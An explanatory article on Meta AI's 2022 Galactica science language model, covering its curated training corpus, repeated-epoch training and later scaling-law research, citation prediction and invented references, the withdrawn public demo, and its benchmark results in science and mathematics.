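# Galactica: Meta AI's 2022 Language Model for Science

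## What was Galactica, and what was it trained on?

Galactica is a family of five language models for science that Meta AI, the artificial intelligence research arm of Facebook's parent company, released in November 2022. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Its size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest Galactica model has 120 billion. Galactica was trained on papers, reference works and scientific databases, and went through them about four times. This selection was much smaller than the broad collections of web text used to train most large models of the time. Meta published the models with a paper and a public demo. It withdrew the demo within days, but the models stayed available under a non-commercial licence.

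### The team and its aim

Galactica came from the team behind Papers with Code, a website that Ross Taylor and Robert Stojnic started in 2018 to help people find the code they needed to reproduce machine-learning papers. The site later added leaderboards of results on standard tests, and Meta bought it in 2019. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Lambert introduces Taylor as the research lead on Galactica, and Taylor says the team had seven or eight people.

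The paper has nine authors, with Taylor listed first and Stojnic last. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) do not say in *Galactica* who did which part, so Stojnic's contribution can't be determined from his place in the list. All of them except Elvis Saravia also co-wrote *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the general-purpose models that Meta released that year. Papers with Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. Its data remain public, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has since added a feed of popular papers with links to their code.

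The team wanted to address information overload in science. In May 2022 researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. Taylor and colleagues argued that search engines only point to documents, or to secondary works such as Wikipedia and the protein database UniProt, which take people considerable work to write and maintain. A language model might instead "store, combine and reason about" scientific knowledge, connect results from separate fields, and write literature reviews or lecture notes on request. The team also had a more immediate use in mind. Taylor told Lambert about an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, under which Galactica would help authors write and supply citations on request.

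The developers were more guarded on the model card, the technical summary released with a model. In Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, they list the main intended users as researchers who study language models in science. They caution against production use without safeguards because the models can hallucinate, or produce fluent text that is false or refers to something that does not exist.

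### How the models work

To train a language model, a team first splits text into tokens. A token may be a word piece, a single digit or, in Galactica's case, a single letter of a protein sequence. Galactica's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The loss is the average penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better. Pre-training repeats this process over billions of tokens. A base model is one that has had no further training to follow instructions or decline requests.

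Galactica writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. This procedure doesn't check facts. It makes a true sentence more likely than a false one only to the extent that the training text does, which is why the project relied so heavily on the choice of corpus.

Galactica is a base model, but the team mixed question-and-answer and other task examples into its training corpus, a practice they call prompt pre-training. They also added special tokens that mark where a citation, a stretch of step-by-step working, a molecule or a protein begins and ends.

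The five models have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion, 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. All five use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, with small changes. They use its decoder-only form, in which each prediction draws only on the tokens before it. Each model has a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most it can take in at once. This is a few pages of prose, less than most papers, and Taylor and colleagues list a longer window as an improvement they would like to see. They trained the largest model on 128 nodes of Nvidia A100 processors. They chose 120 billion parameters because it was the most that would fit on a single node, so that other researchers could run the model.

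### The corpus

Galactica's training corpus contains 106 billion tokens. Taylor and colleagues put the training corpora of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both general models, at 300 billion tokens or more.

| Source | Share of tokens | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and abstracts | 83.0% | 88 billion | 48 million |
| Code | 6.9% | 7 billion | 2 million |
| Reference material | 6.5% | 7 billion | 8 million |
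| Knowledge bases | 2.0% | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Filtered web pages | 1.0% | 1 billion | 0.9 million |
| Task examples | 0.3% | 0.4 billion | 1.3 million |
| Other | 0.2% | 0.2 billion | 0.02 million |

About 40 million of the 48 million papers are abstracts alone, mostly from the indexes PubMed and Semantic Scholar, because the full texts were not open access. These abstracts supply only about a tenth of the tokens from papers. Most of the tokens come from the roughly eight million full texts: 35 billion from arXiv (a third of the whole corpus), 23 billion from the biomedical archive PubMed Central, and 18 billion from Semantic Scholar. The collection runs up to July 2022.

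The code comes from academic repositories in the Papers with Code index. Wikipedia accounts for 5 of the 7 billion tokens of reference material, and the rest includes Stack Exchange answers, open textbooks and university course notes. The knowledge bases cover chemical compounds, proteins, integer sequences and exoplanets, among other things, but the team chose to include only a small share of the known molecules and proteins. To select web pages, they trained a classifier to find scientific sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, then reviewed its suggestions by hand and chose about 200 domains. They also added PDFs from universities and similar sites.

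The team converted all the training data to markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings and other structure, so that knowledge from different sources could blend. They ran papers through a modified version of GROBID, a tool that extracts text, titles, authors and citations from PDFs, and recovered the mathematics from LaTeX source files where these existed.

A program then deduplicated the corpus, apart from a few exempted sources, by searching for identical stretches of 100 bytes or more, about the length of a sentence. It merged duplicates no more than four bytes apart, narrowed the resulting stretches to paragraph boundaries and deleted them, taking the files in a fixed order that gave some sources priority. Deduplication matters for any claim about repetition because four passes through a corpus full of hidden copies may expose the model to some passages dozens of times.

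### What "curated" meant

Taylor and colleagues call the corpus "high-quality and highly curated", and contrast it with the uncurated web text used to train other models. Their strictest published rules apply to the Semantic Scholar papers. They dropped whole fields from this set over "quality concerns": psychology, business, art, economics, geography, history, political science, philosophy and sociology. They also dropped all papers not in English and journals with words such as "law", "politics" or "religion" in the title. Finally, they excluded any journal with an impact factor below 1, which they approximated from the number of its papers in the dataset and the citations those papers had received.

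These filters select papers by field, language and venue, not by whether their claims are right. Citations measure attention, so a cut-off based on them disadvantages small fields and regional journals regardless of the quality of their work. Preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv, many of which no journal had yet reviewed, were included without having to meet an impact factor cut-off. The boundaries were also somewhat uneven. For instance, the training data excluded economics papers from Semantic Scholar but included questions and answers from Stack Exchange's economics site.

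"Curated" is a fair description of the corpus in that people chose the sources and most of the noise of the open web is absent, but it is less fair if it suggests that the contents were verified. The developers concede on the model card that a high-quality academic corpus does not prevent hallucination, especially for less cited concepts.

### Four passes through the same text

The corpus of 106 billion tokens was small for a model of this size, so the team repeated it. They trained on 450 billion tokens in total, or about 4.25 complete passes through the corpus, called epochs. Repeating data risks overfitting, where a model gets better at predicting the training text but worse at everything else. Researchers check for this by setting some text aside and tracking the model's loss on it, called the validation loss.

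Galactica's validation loss kept falling through four epochs at every model size. The 120-billion-parameter model began to overfit at the start of the fifth, on all categories of source at once, and the team stopped training there. On a set of unfamiliar proteins, though, overfitting began about an epoch earlier. Repeating the data did not appear to harm scores on BIG-bench, a collection of mostly non-scientific tests.

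Advice at the time favored a single pass through the training data, as *One Epoch Is All You Need* had argued in 2019. For the same amount of training, a model that makes E passes is trained on only 1/E as much distinct text. Its examples also repeat, which would almost never happen if one kept drawing fresh text from the world, and this mismatch is a main cause of overfitting. Taylor and colleagues cite 2022 research that found repeated tokens harmful, and call their own result unexpected.

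The other piece of advice came from DeepMind, which had described a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla earlier in 2022. DeepMind found that many large models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion. Chinchilla trained on 1,400 billion tokens, or 1,400/70 = 20 per parameter. The largest Galactica model had 450/120 = 3.75 tokens per parameter, or less than one if each distinct token is counted only once. The smaller models had many more tokens per parameter, with 15 for the 30-billion-parameter version.

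By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations for Galactica's largest run. At Chinchilla's ratio, the same amount of computation would have trained a model of about 52 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, ten times as many as the corpus held. Matching that ratio exactly would therefore have required either far more text or about ten epochs.

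Taylor and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why repetition did so little damage. One is a "quality factor", meaning that curated text may hold more value per token, so a model can keep learning from it for longer. The other is a "modality factor", meaning that scientific text may have this property by its nature. They acknowledge that they tested neither explanation, which would have required at least a matching run on ordinary web text, repeated the same number of times. They still suggest that the field might be giving too much weight to the number of tokens and too little to filtering for quality.

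### How the claim has fared

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, also noted that Galactica's makers had not compared it with a model trained for one epoch on unique data, so nobody could tell how much repetition had hurt performance. Muennighoff and colleagues made that comparison using general web text, with more than 400 training runs and models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one pair of runs, a model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. Differences that small did not appear in downstream task results.

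They summarised the results in a formula for the effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15.4. A repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one when R is small, but its value approaches zero as R grows. By this formula, Galactica's 450 billion training tokens (U = 106 billion, R = 3.25) were worth about 416 billion new ones, a loss of under 8%. The constant comes from web text and may differ for scientific papers.

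This supports Galactica's result but weakens both suggested explanations for it. If training on ordinary web text for four epochs also does a model almost no harm, then the quality of the corpus and the nature of science explain little of the result.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested more directly whether higher-quality data tolerates more repetition. They repeated three web datasets of increasing quality and found that the better ones produced better models but did not tolerate repetition any better. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, similarly report that overfitting began after about as many repeats on a heavily filtered educational corpus as on the ordinary version. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, gives the idea more support. Training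 on a dense, filtered subset kept improving results well beyond four epochs, and a model with a billion parameters gained a further 2.08 points on average when its training doubled from 100 to 200 billion tokens. This is good evidence that dense text can remain useful over many passes, but weaker evidence that density is the reason.

Taylor and colleagues' practical advice has held up better than their explanation. Fang and colleagues compared ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset with one epoch on the collection it came from, which was ten times larger. The filtered set gave better results across a wide range of training budgets, provided that they increased weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting by keeping parameters small. A team with a fixed budget can therefore do well by filtering strictly and repeating the data, as Galactica's team did, even though filtering does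 not make the text more repeatable.

It is less clear whether the team divided its compute well between model size and training length. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded in a case study of Galactica that the largest model should have been much smaller and trained for longer. They also thought that a small rise in validation loss was no reason to stop training. The table compares their alternative with the two real models.

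| | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, largest | 120 billion | 450 billion | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | – | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Alternative from Muennighoff and colleagues | 40 billion | 1,350 billion | 12.75 | 34 | 3.2 × 10²³ |

They guessed that Galactica's makers chose a larger model because they expected little benefit from repeating data. The Galactica paper instead attributes the model's size to what would fit on one node.

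Two later papers cast doubt on the recommendation. The formula above implies that a given number of passes multiplies a dataset's value by the same factor, whatever its size. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) challenges this with a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. If its result carries over to language models, a corpus of 106 billion tokens could usefully be repeated more times than the small datasets in most experiments.

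Lovelace and colleagues raise a more direct objection, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Muennighoff and colleagues had built their formula on a baseline fitted to another group's training runs. It explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch results, but 99% after Lovelace and colleagues refitted it. With the corrected baseline, the advice reversed to favor larger models trained for fewer epochs. In one of Lovelace and colleagues' tests, with 500 million distinct tokens and equal budgets, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs clearly beat a 950-million-parameter model trained for seven.

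Their own law adds an explicit penalty for overfitting. In its simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the number of repeats times the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. That ratio is 120/106, or about 1.1, for Galactica's largest model and about 0.28 for the next largest. The penalty should therefore be four times as large for the largest model, which is consistent with that model being the one that began to overfit.

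On this account, the choice of a very large model and few epochs looks more sensible than it did in 2023. But Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to about 1 billion parameters and tested it on models of up to 5 billion. Neither group trained a model anywhere near 120 billion parameters or used a mainly scientific corpus, so both verdicts on Galactica are long extrapolations. Stronger weight decay might also have delayed Galactica's overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting coefficient by about 70%, and Meta AI had used 0.1.

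## Could it cite real papers and write accurate text?

Galactica often named the right paper for a well-known idea, but for obscure ideas it tended to pick the wrong paper or make one up. It also wrote false statements as fluently as true ones. The team documented the citation errors in some detail in its own tests, and users of the public demo easily ran into both problems.

### The citation token

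Before training, the team rewrote every reference in the papers in one standard form: the title of the cited paper and the surname of its first author, between the special tokens [START_REF] and [END_REF]. In the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, the words "long short-term memory" now came just before this string:

[START_REF]Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter[END_REF]

The model learned to predict citations like any other text, so a user could end a passage with [START_REF] and the model would continue with a title and a surname. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a passage on numerical integration ends with the statement that two algorithms converge faster than random sampling. The model suggested "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms" by Bach, which is a real paper.

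The model doesn't look such a title up in a list, so nothing stops it from writing one that no paper has.

### Three tests of citing

The team compared Galactica with two kinds of search. A keyword search matched the query against each paper's title, abstract and snippets of text in which other papers had cited it. An embedding search turned the query and each paper into lists of numbers and returned the papers whose numbers were closest to the query's. The team tested the embedding search both as released and after training it on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers.

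| Task | Items | Galactica, largest | Best search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% (keyword) |
| Name the paper that introduced a concept from another field | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% (keyword) |
| Name the paper cited at a given point in an arXiv paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% (trained embedding) |

Accuracy rose steadily with model size. On citations in context, it went from 7.1% for the smallest model to 36.6% for the largest.

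These are large margins, but the comparison doesn't account for the kind of error each system makes. A search always returns a paper that exists, whereas Galactica may invent one, and Taylor and colleagues don't report how many of the largest model's wrong answers were inventions. They also didn't test a system that searches first and then has a language model choose among the results. Researchers do something like this when they scan the results of a search and rephrase the query.

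The machine-learning test may also have favored Galactica. The team took the test's concepts from Papers with Code, and the training corpus included pages from that site explaining machine-learning methods, so the model may have read some of the answers almost word for word. But the in-context score probably understates how useful the suggestions were, because several papers can often support the same sentence and the test accepted only the one the authors had cited.

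### The pull of popular papers

A model that falls back on famous papers when unsure would send them even more citations. Taylor told Lambert that this "rich get richer" effect was the team's main worry about the planned use in Overleaf. To measure it, they counted how often each paper appeared as a reference in the corpus, both for the papers that authors had actually cited and for the ones Galactica predicted. They then compared the two sets of counts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

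D = max over n of |F_predicted(n) − F_actual(n)|

Here F(n) is the share of references that appear n times or fewer in the corpus. If D is zero, the model's suggestions contain the same mix of famous and obscure papers as the real citations. D fell as the models grew, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the largest model was still biased towards popular papers and would probably need something added before it could be used in production.

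D measures only the overall mix of citations, so a model could score a perfect zero while naming the wrong paper every time. Researchers writing in The Conversation also pointed out that existing citation patterns disadvantage some groups, and that a tool that reproduces them could entrench this. Taylor recalled that when the model couldn't identify a paper to cite, it sometimes gave a general review paper.

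### Titles or codes?

The team had considered identifying papers by an alphanumeric code instead of a title. They trained one 6.7-billion-parameter model with titles and another with codes, then asked each model for the papers behind 1,705 machine-learning methods. The table shows part of the results, grouped by how many times the dataset mentioned the paper.

| Mentions | Titles: correct | Titles: invented | Titles: real but wrong | Codes: correct | Codes: invented | Codes: real but wrong |
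|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 94.7% |
| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 3.0% | 58.2% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 35.4% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The words in a paper's title relate to the surrounding text, which helps a model predict the title. For example, a model that knows what the method ResNet does can partly work out the title of the paper behind it, "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition". An identifier code contains no such clues, so the model has to memorise it. But a model that can work towards a title from its subject can also make up a plausible title that nobody has used.

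For a method mentioned once, the title version was right more than seven times as often as the code version, but over half of its answers were papers that didn't exist. The code version rarely made up papers, but about 95% of its answers were real papers on something else. Invented titles are easier to catch because a search for them finds nothing, while users have to read at least the abstract of a real paper to notice that it's irrelevant. Titles were therefore better for users who looked up every reference, but riskier for those who pasted references in without reading them.

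Both versions were right 78.6% of the time for the most mentioned methods. A parallel test on 4,735 datasets gave similar results, though weaker ones for rare items. For datasets mentioned once, the title version was right only 1.4% of the time and invented a paper 62.5% of the time.

Taylor and colleagues chose titles to identify cited papers, and say that inventing papers was a greater problem in smaller models. They published this breakdown only for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so how often the largest model invented papers is unknown.

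### Three days in public

Meta opened the demo on 15 November 2022 and, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), took it down on 17 November. Users were posting Galactica's mistakes within hours of its launch. Vice reported that it credited real researchers with nonexistent papers and linked to nonexistent code repositories. Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative" in every case he tried. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* lists a made-up study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and an article claiming that Black people have no language of their own.

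Experts found errors when they asked ordinary questions, as well as when their prompts invited nonsense. The researchers in The Conversation asked about their own fields and got answers that used the right buzzwords but contained errors, such as a mix-up between related algorithms. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, published her prompts and the answers. She asked for the maximum power of a room-temperature microwave laser and got a figure about a billion times too high. When she asked for a citation for the first proven room-temperature fusion, which has never happened, the model cited a book that doesn't exist. She ran these tests on one of the smaller Galactica models after the demo had closed, so they are weaker evidence about the largest model.

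Galactica did better on word embeddings, a standard topic in machine learning. One user posted its unedited article on them, and the explanation was broadly correct. This fits the citation tests, where the model did best on what its corpus covered most. The posted examples show that serious errors were easy to produce, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because nobody drew a random sample of prompts and checked the answers.

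Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the model in the comments under *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. He described Galactica as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author may type next, and as a research project, not a product. He compared complaints about harmful prompts to a call to ban kitchen knives because people can stab someone with them. He thought critics greatly overestimated the risk of a flood of scientific misinformation.

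The keyboard comparison reasonably describes how an expert might have used the model. The critics in The Conversation similarly allowed that it could serve as a fancy autocomplete for people already competent in a subject. But LeCun had introduced it on launch day by tweeting that it "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". People tested it as the tool he described, one that would do the author's work. Gelman also replied that if a demo is meant to find weaknesses, hostile prompts are a legitimate way to look for them.

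### What went wrong with the demo

Taylor gave his account a year later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). He wrote that the team was overstretched and released "a base model without checks". They had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and assumed people would take the model "warts and all". They also wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, which would help with later training. He conceded that they "should have known better".

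The demo had a filter for offensive topics but no way to check facts. The filter also drew complaints. Vice reported that queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing.

In his interview with Lambert, Taylor added a technical cause. The team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7 to get better prose, at the expense of citation accuracy. Temperature controls how closely a program follows the model's ranking when it picks the next token. If the model gives token i the probability p_i, the program picks it with probability

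q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the program always picks the likeliest token. At T = 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.7 these become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, so the program passes over the likeliest token about three times in ten.

Randomly sampling the next token adds variety to ordinary prose, where several words would often work. But a paper's title usually has only one correct next token, so sampling a single wrong one can turn a real title into a fictional one.

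Taylor saw the invented citations more as an implementation problem than as a failure of the method. That is probably part of the explanation, but a lower sampling temperature only makes a model choose its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer may still be wrong. In the team's in-context test, the largest model failed to name the cited paper 63% of the time.

### Truthfulness, stereotypes and toxicity

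Before the launch, the team measured Galactica's truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In the multiple-choice version, the largest Galactica model scored 26%, against 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two open general-purpose models of about 175 billion parameters. Taylor and colleagues call Galactica's score low in absolute terms and infer that poor training data can't be the only reason language models struggle with the test.

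Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, later told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The TruthfulQA result is consistent with this, but Galactica's lead was small and the test doesn't involve citations or long passages.

Results on stereotypes were more favorable. CrowS-Pairs contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT 69.5, although Galactica had the worst score of the three on age. Galactica also scored best on StereoSet, a similar benchmark on which higher is better, with 65.6 against 60.8 for GPT-3 and 60.0 for OPT.

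To measure toxicity, the team had Galactica continue each of 5,000 prompts 25 times and scored the results with an automatic classifier. Its continuations were substantially less toxic than those of the other models.

These scores are consistent with the racist articles from the demo. Each continuation in the toxicity test was only 20 tokens long, while demo users asked for whole articles and sometimes chose topics to elicit offensive text. A model with a low average rate can also still produce some toxic text, and when many people are looking for it, they will find some quickly.

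Taylor and colleagues wrote that language models needed another layer to check that their output was correct, and called this critical for production use. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng supported the research but would have preferred a more thorough assessment of benefits and harms before the demo.

### Invented references since 2022

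Later audits are relevant to the dispute between LeCun and his critics, although they cover language models in general and none traces an error to Galactica. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, which resembles the popularity bias that Galactica's makers had measured.

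*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises another audit, which Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Their total is far smaller than Yin's, partly because they counted individual cases in biomedical papers, while Yin's figure is an estimate that includes preprint servers.

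Computer science shows the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, used manual checks and found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's.

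Topaz told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the audit did not establish a cause, and that paper mills and weak journal checks may also contribute. Language models are still very likely a major cause. The rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new chatbots would have reached print, and Yin found more invented references in manuscripts whose wording suggests AI assistance. The critics of 2022 were right that the problem would grow, though "flood" is still too strong for one found in fewer than one in 200 biomedical papers. In Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received neither a correction nor a retraction.

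### Memory or retrieval?

Taylor and colleagues suggested that a model's memory might one day replace storing and retrieving documents, and used their citation tests as evidence. Elsewhere in the paper they were more cautious, expecting that larger models would still need retrieval for fine-grained facts.

Later work supports the cautious version. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches the scientific literature before it writes. Its developers found that models working from memory cited many non-existent papers, but did not observe this problem in their own system. *CiteME* (2024) tested models on passages that each point unambiguously to a single paper. Leading models of the time named the right paper in only 4.2% to 18.5% of cases, far below human performance. *CiteME* also introduced an agent that looks for the paper online. According to *CiteGuard* (2025), this agent did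 better than direct prompting but still worse than people.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, so those percentages are a poor guide to what current ones can recall. But no model can recall papers that appear after its training ends, which for Galactica meant everything after July 2022. Rare papers are also the hardest to recall, and they are the ones researchers most need help with. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find cited papers with search tools instead of relying on memory as Galactica did. The model has 4 billion parameters, a thirtieth of Galactica's size, and they set aside citations from 2025 publications to test it.

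Memory still matters in such systems, because a model needs some knowledge of a field to choose search terms and judge the results. Galactica's wide lead over plain search suggests that this knowledge is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can do without search.

Retrieval also leaves part of the problem unsolved. *MuninAI* (2026), in a survey of recent work, distinguishes checking that a source exists from checking that it supports the claim. A system that copies its references from an index of real papers passes the first check, but it can still attach the wrong paper to a sentence, as the code version of Galactica usually did with obscure methods. *CiteGuard* proposes several papers for each claim, and human reviewers found that some of them were relevant but missing from the benchmark's answer key.

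## How well did it answer science questions and solve mathematics?

Galactica clearly outscored the other large open models of 2022 on science questions, and it beat Google's much larger PaLM at mathematics. But it was weaker than DeepMind's Chinchilla in most school and university subjects, and some of its best-known scores came from tests whose practice questions were in its training corpus. These results came from the choice of corpus and three other design decisions: splitting numbers into single digits, giving the model a marker for step-by-step working, and mixing task examples into pre-training.

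### Numbers as single digits

Galactica splits every number into single digits, so 737612.62 becomes nine tokens, including the decimal point. Most vocabularies contain many multi-digit tokens, which can split two similar numbers in quite different ways. PaLM and Meta's later LLaMA models also split numbers into single digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024), whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have separate tokens for numbers of up to three digits.

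Taylor and colleagues don't report testing this choice on its own, but outside researchers tested the model's arithmetic. In *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave a range of models 401 expressions, from small sums to logarithms. The two largest Galactica models each got 45.1% right, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4, 28.4% for the largest LLaMA, 21.7% for OPT and 20.2% for BLOOM. The largest Galactica model solved 69% of the additions and subtractions, 24% of the divisions and none of the logarithms.

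Yuan and colleagues credit both Galactica's single-digit tokens and the large amount of LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, in its corpus. Their results can't separate the two effects. LLaMA also splits numbers into digits but did much worse, while GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that they don't list as splitting digits, beat every LLaMA model with 35.4%. *Goat* (2023) offers better evidence for digit tokens. It trained several models on the same arithmetic problems, and LLaMA did better than BLOOM, OPT and others. Digit splitting isn't essential, though, since Llama 3, which has multi-digit tokens, got every simple addition and subtraction right in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025).

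### The working-memory token

A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, which is often too little for a problem with several steps. Chain-of-thought prompting addresses this by having the model write out its intermediate results. Taylor and colleagues saw two weaknesses in that method. Users had to find a prompt that worked reliably, often with worked examples that took up space in the context window. Solutions posted online also leave out steps that people did in their heads, so a model trained on them learns to skip steps too.

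The team's alternative was a special token, `<work>`, that marks the start of the model's full working. A matching token marks the end, and the answer follows. The team used four small datasets to teach the model this format.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneSmallStep | 9,314 | 3.4 million | Problems generated from 50 templates |
| GSM8K training set | 7,473 | 3.5 million | School word problems |
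| Khan Problems | 3,835 | 1.5 million | Mathematics exercises |
| Workout | 921 | 0.5 million | Problems the team wrote out, using examples from the internet |

Together they make up less than 0.01% of the corpus. The team considered Workout the best of the four and thought more examples like it would bring large gains.

The paper illustrates the token with a physics problem. A needle 35 mm long rests on water whose surface tension is 0.0728 newtons per meter. How much force, beyond the needle's weight, would lift it off? Surface tension is a force per unit of length, and the water pulls along both sides of the needle, so the force is

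F = 0.0728 × (2 × 0.035) ≈ 0.0051 newtons

The working in the example answer includes the formula, the substituted numbers and their rearrangement, followed by a short Python program for the multiplication. An ordinary computer can run the program and insert the result, and the model then gives its answer. The working doesn't show where the 2 comes from, which is the kind of gap the token was meant to close.

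The team left the Python option off in its experiments, so the model had to do all the arithmetic itself. They noticed that the model made more mistakes when it imitated the GSM8K examples, probably because these led it to write too many separate programs. It was also more likely to go wrong when its working was longer.

### Prompt pre-training

Developers already knew they could improve a pre-trained model by instruction tuning, which means training it further on tasks phrased as instructions. Smaller models tuned on tasks or questions had beaten much larger ones on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Taylor and colleagues inferred that small models may have the necessary knowledge but have seen too few questions and answers to apply it.

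The team therefore took the training sets of many existing benchmarks, rewrote them as text with varied wording, and included them in the corpus from the start. These examples came to 358 million tokens, about three-quarters of them on chemical properties. Multiple-choice questions made up 31 million tokens and included about 181,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The team expected this method to harm the model's general abilities less than instruction tuning would, but didn't compare the two.

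Because of this practice, the paper labels each question-answering result as in-domain, if the benchmark's own training set was in the corpus, or out-of-domain.

### The main results

The table gives the scores of the largest Galactica model.

| Test | Galactica | Galactica's conditions | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX equations | 68.2% | Zero-shot | GPT-3, 49.0% (zero-shot) |
| Mathematical MMLU | 41.3% | Working-memory token, zero-shot | Chinchilla, 35.7% (5-shot) |
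| Mathematical MMLU | 35.8% | Direct answer, zero-shot | Chinchilla, 35.7% (5-shot) |
| MATH | 20.4% | Chain-of-thought, 5-shot | PaLM, 8.8%; Minerva, 33.6% (both 5-shot) |
| MATH | 16.6% | Working-memory token | As above |
| PubMedQA | 77.6% | Zero-shot, in-domain | Best fine-tuned model, 72.2% |
| MedMCQA | 52.9% | Zero-shot, in-domain | Best fine-tuned model, 41.0% |
| BIG-bench, 57 tasks | 48.7% | 5-shot | OPT, 43.4% (5-shot) |

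The team gave Galactica the names of 434 well-known equations and checked by hand whether it wrote them correctly. It scored 83.5% in mathematics but only 36.4% in economics. In smaller tests of factual recall, it beat GPT-3 on chemical reactions (43.1% to 35.1%) and mineral groups (29.4% to 18.3%), but was slightly behind BLOOM on biomedical facts (8.0% to 9.7%). The team had used these tests during development to find gaps in the corpus and decide how to change it, so the results are good evidence that a model can absorb such facts, but the comparisons with other models are biased in Galactica's favor.

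Mathematical MMLU has five subjects, from elementary mathematics to formal logic. The working-memory token helped most in elementary mathematics, where it raised the score from 38.1% to 54.2%, but it lowered the score in abstract algebra. The published average may understate the gain, because weighting the subjects by their number of questions reproduces Galactica's 35.8% without the token and Chinchilla's 35.7%, but gives 43.8% with the token.

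The token did not always help. On 261 MMLU questions from a wider range of technical subjects, Galactica scored 42.4% with it, while PaLM scored 19.1% with chain-of-thought prompting, which is worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that both models would have done better by answering directly.

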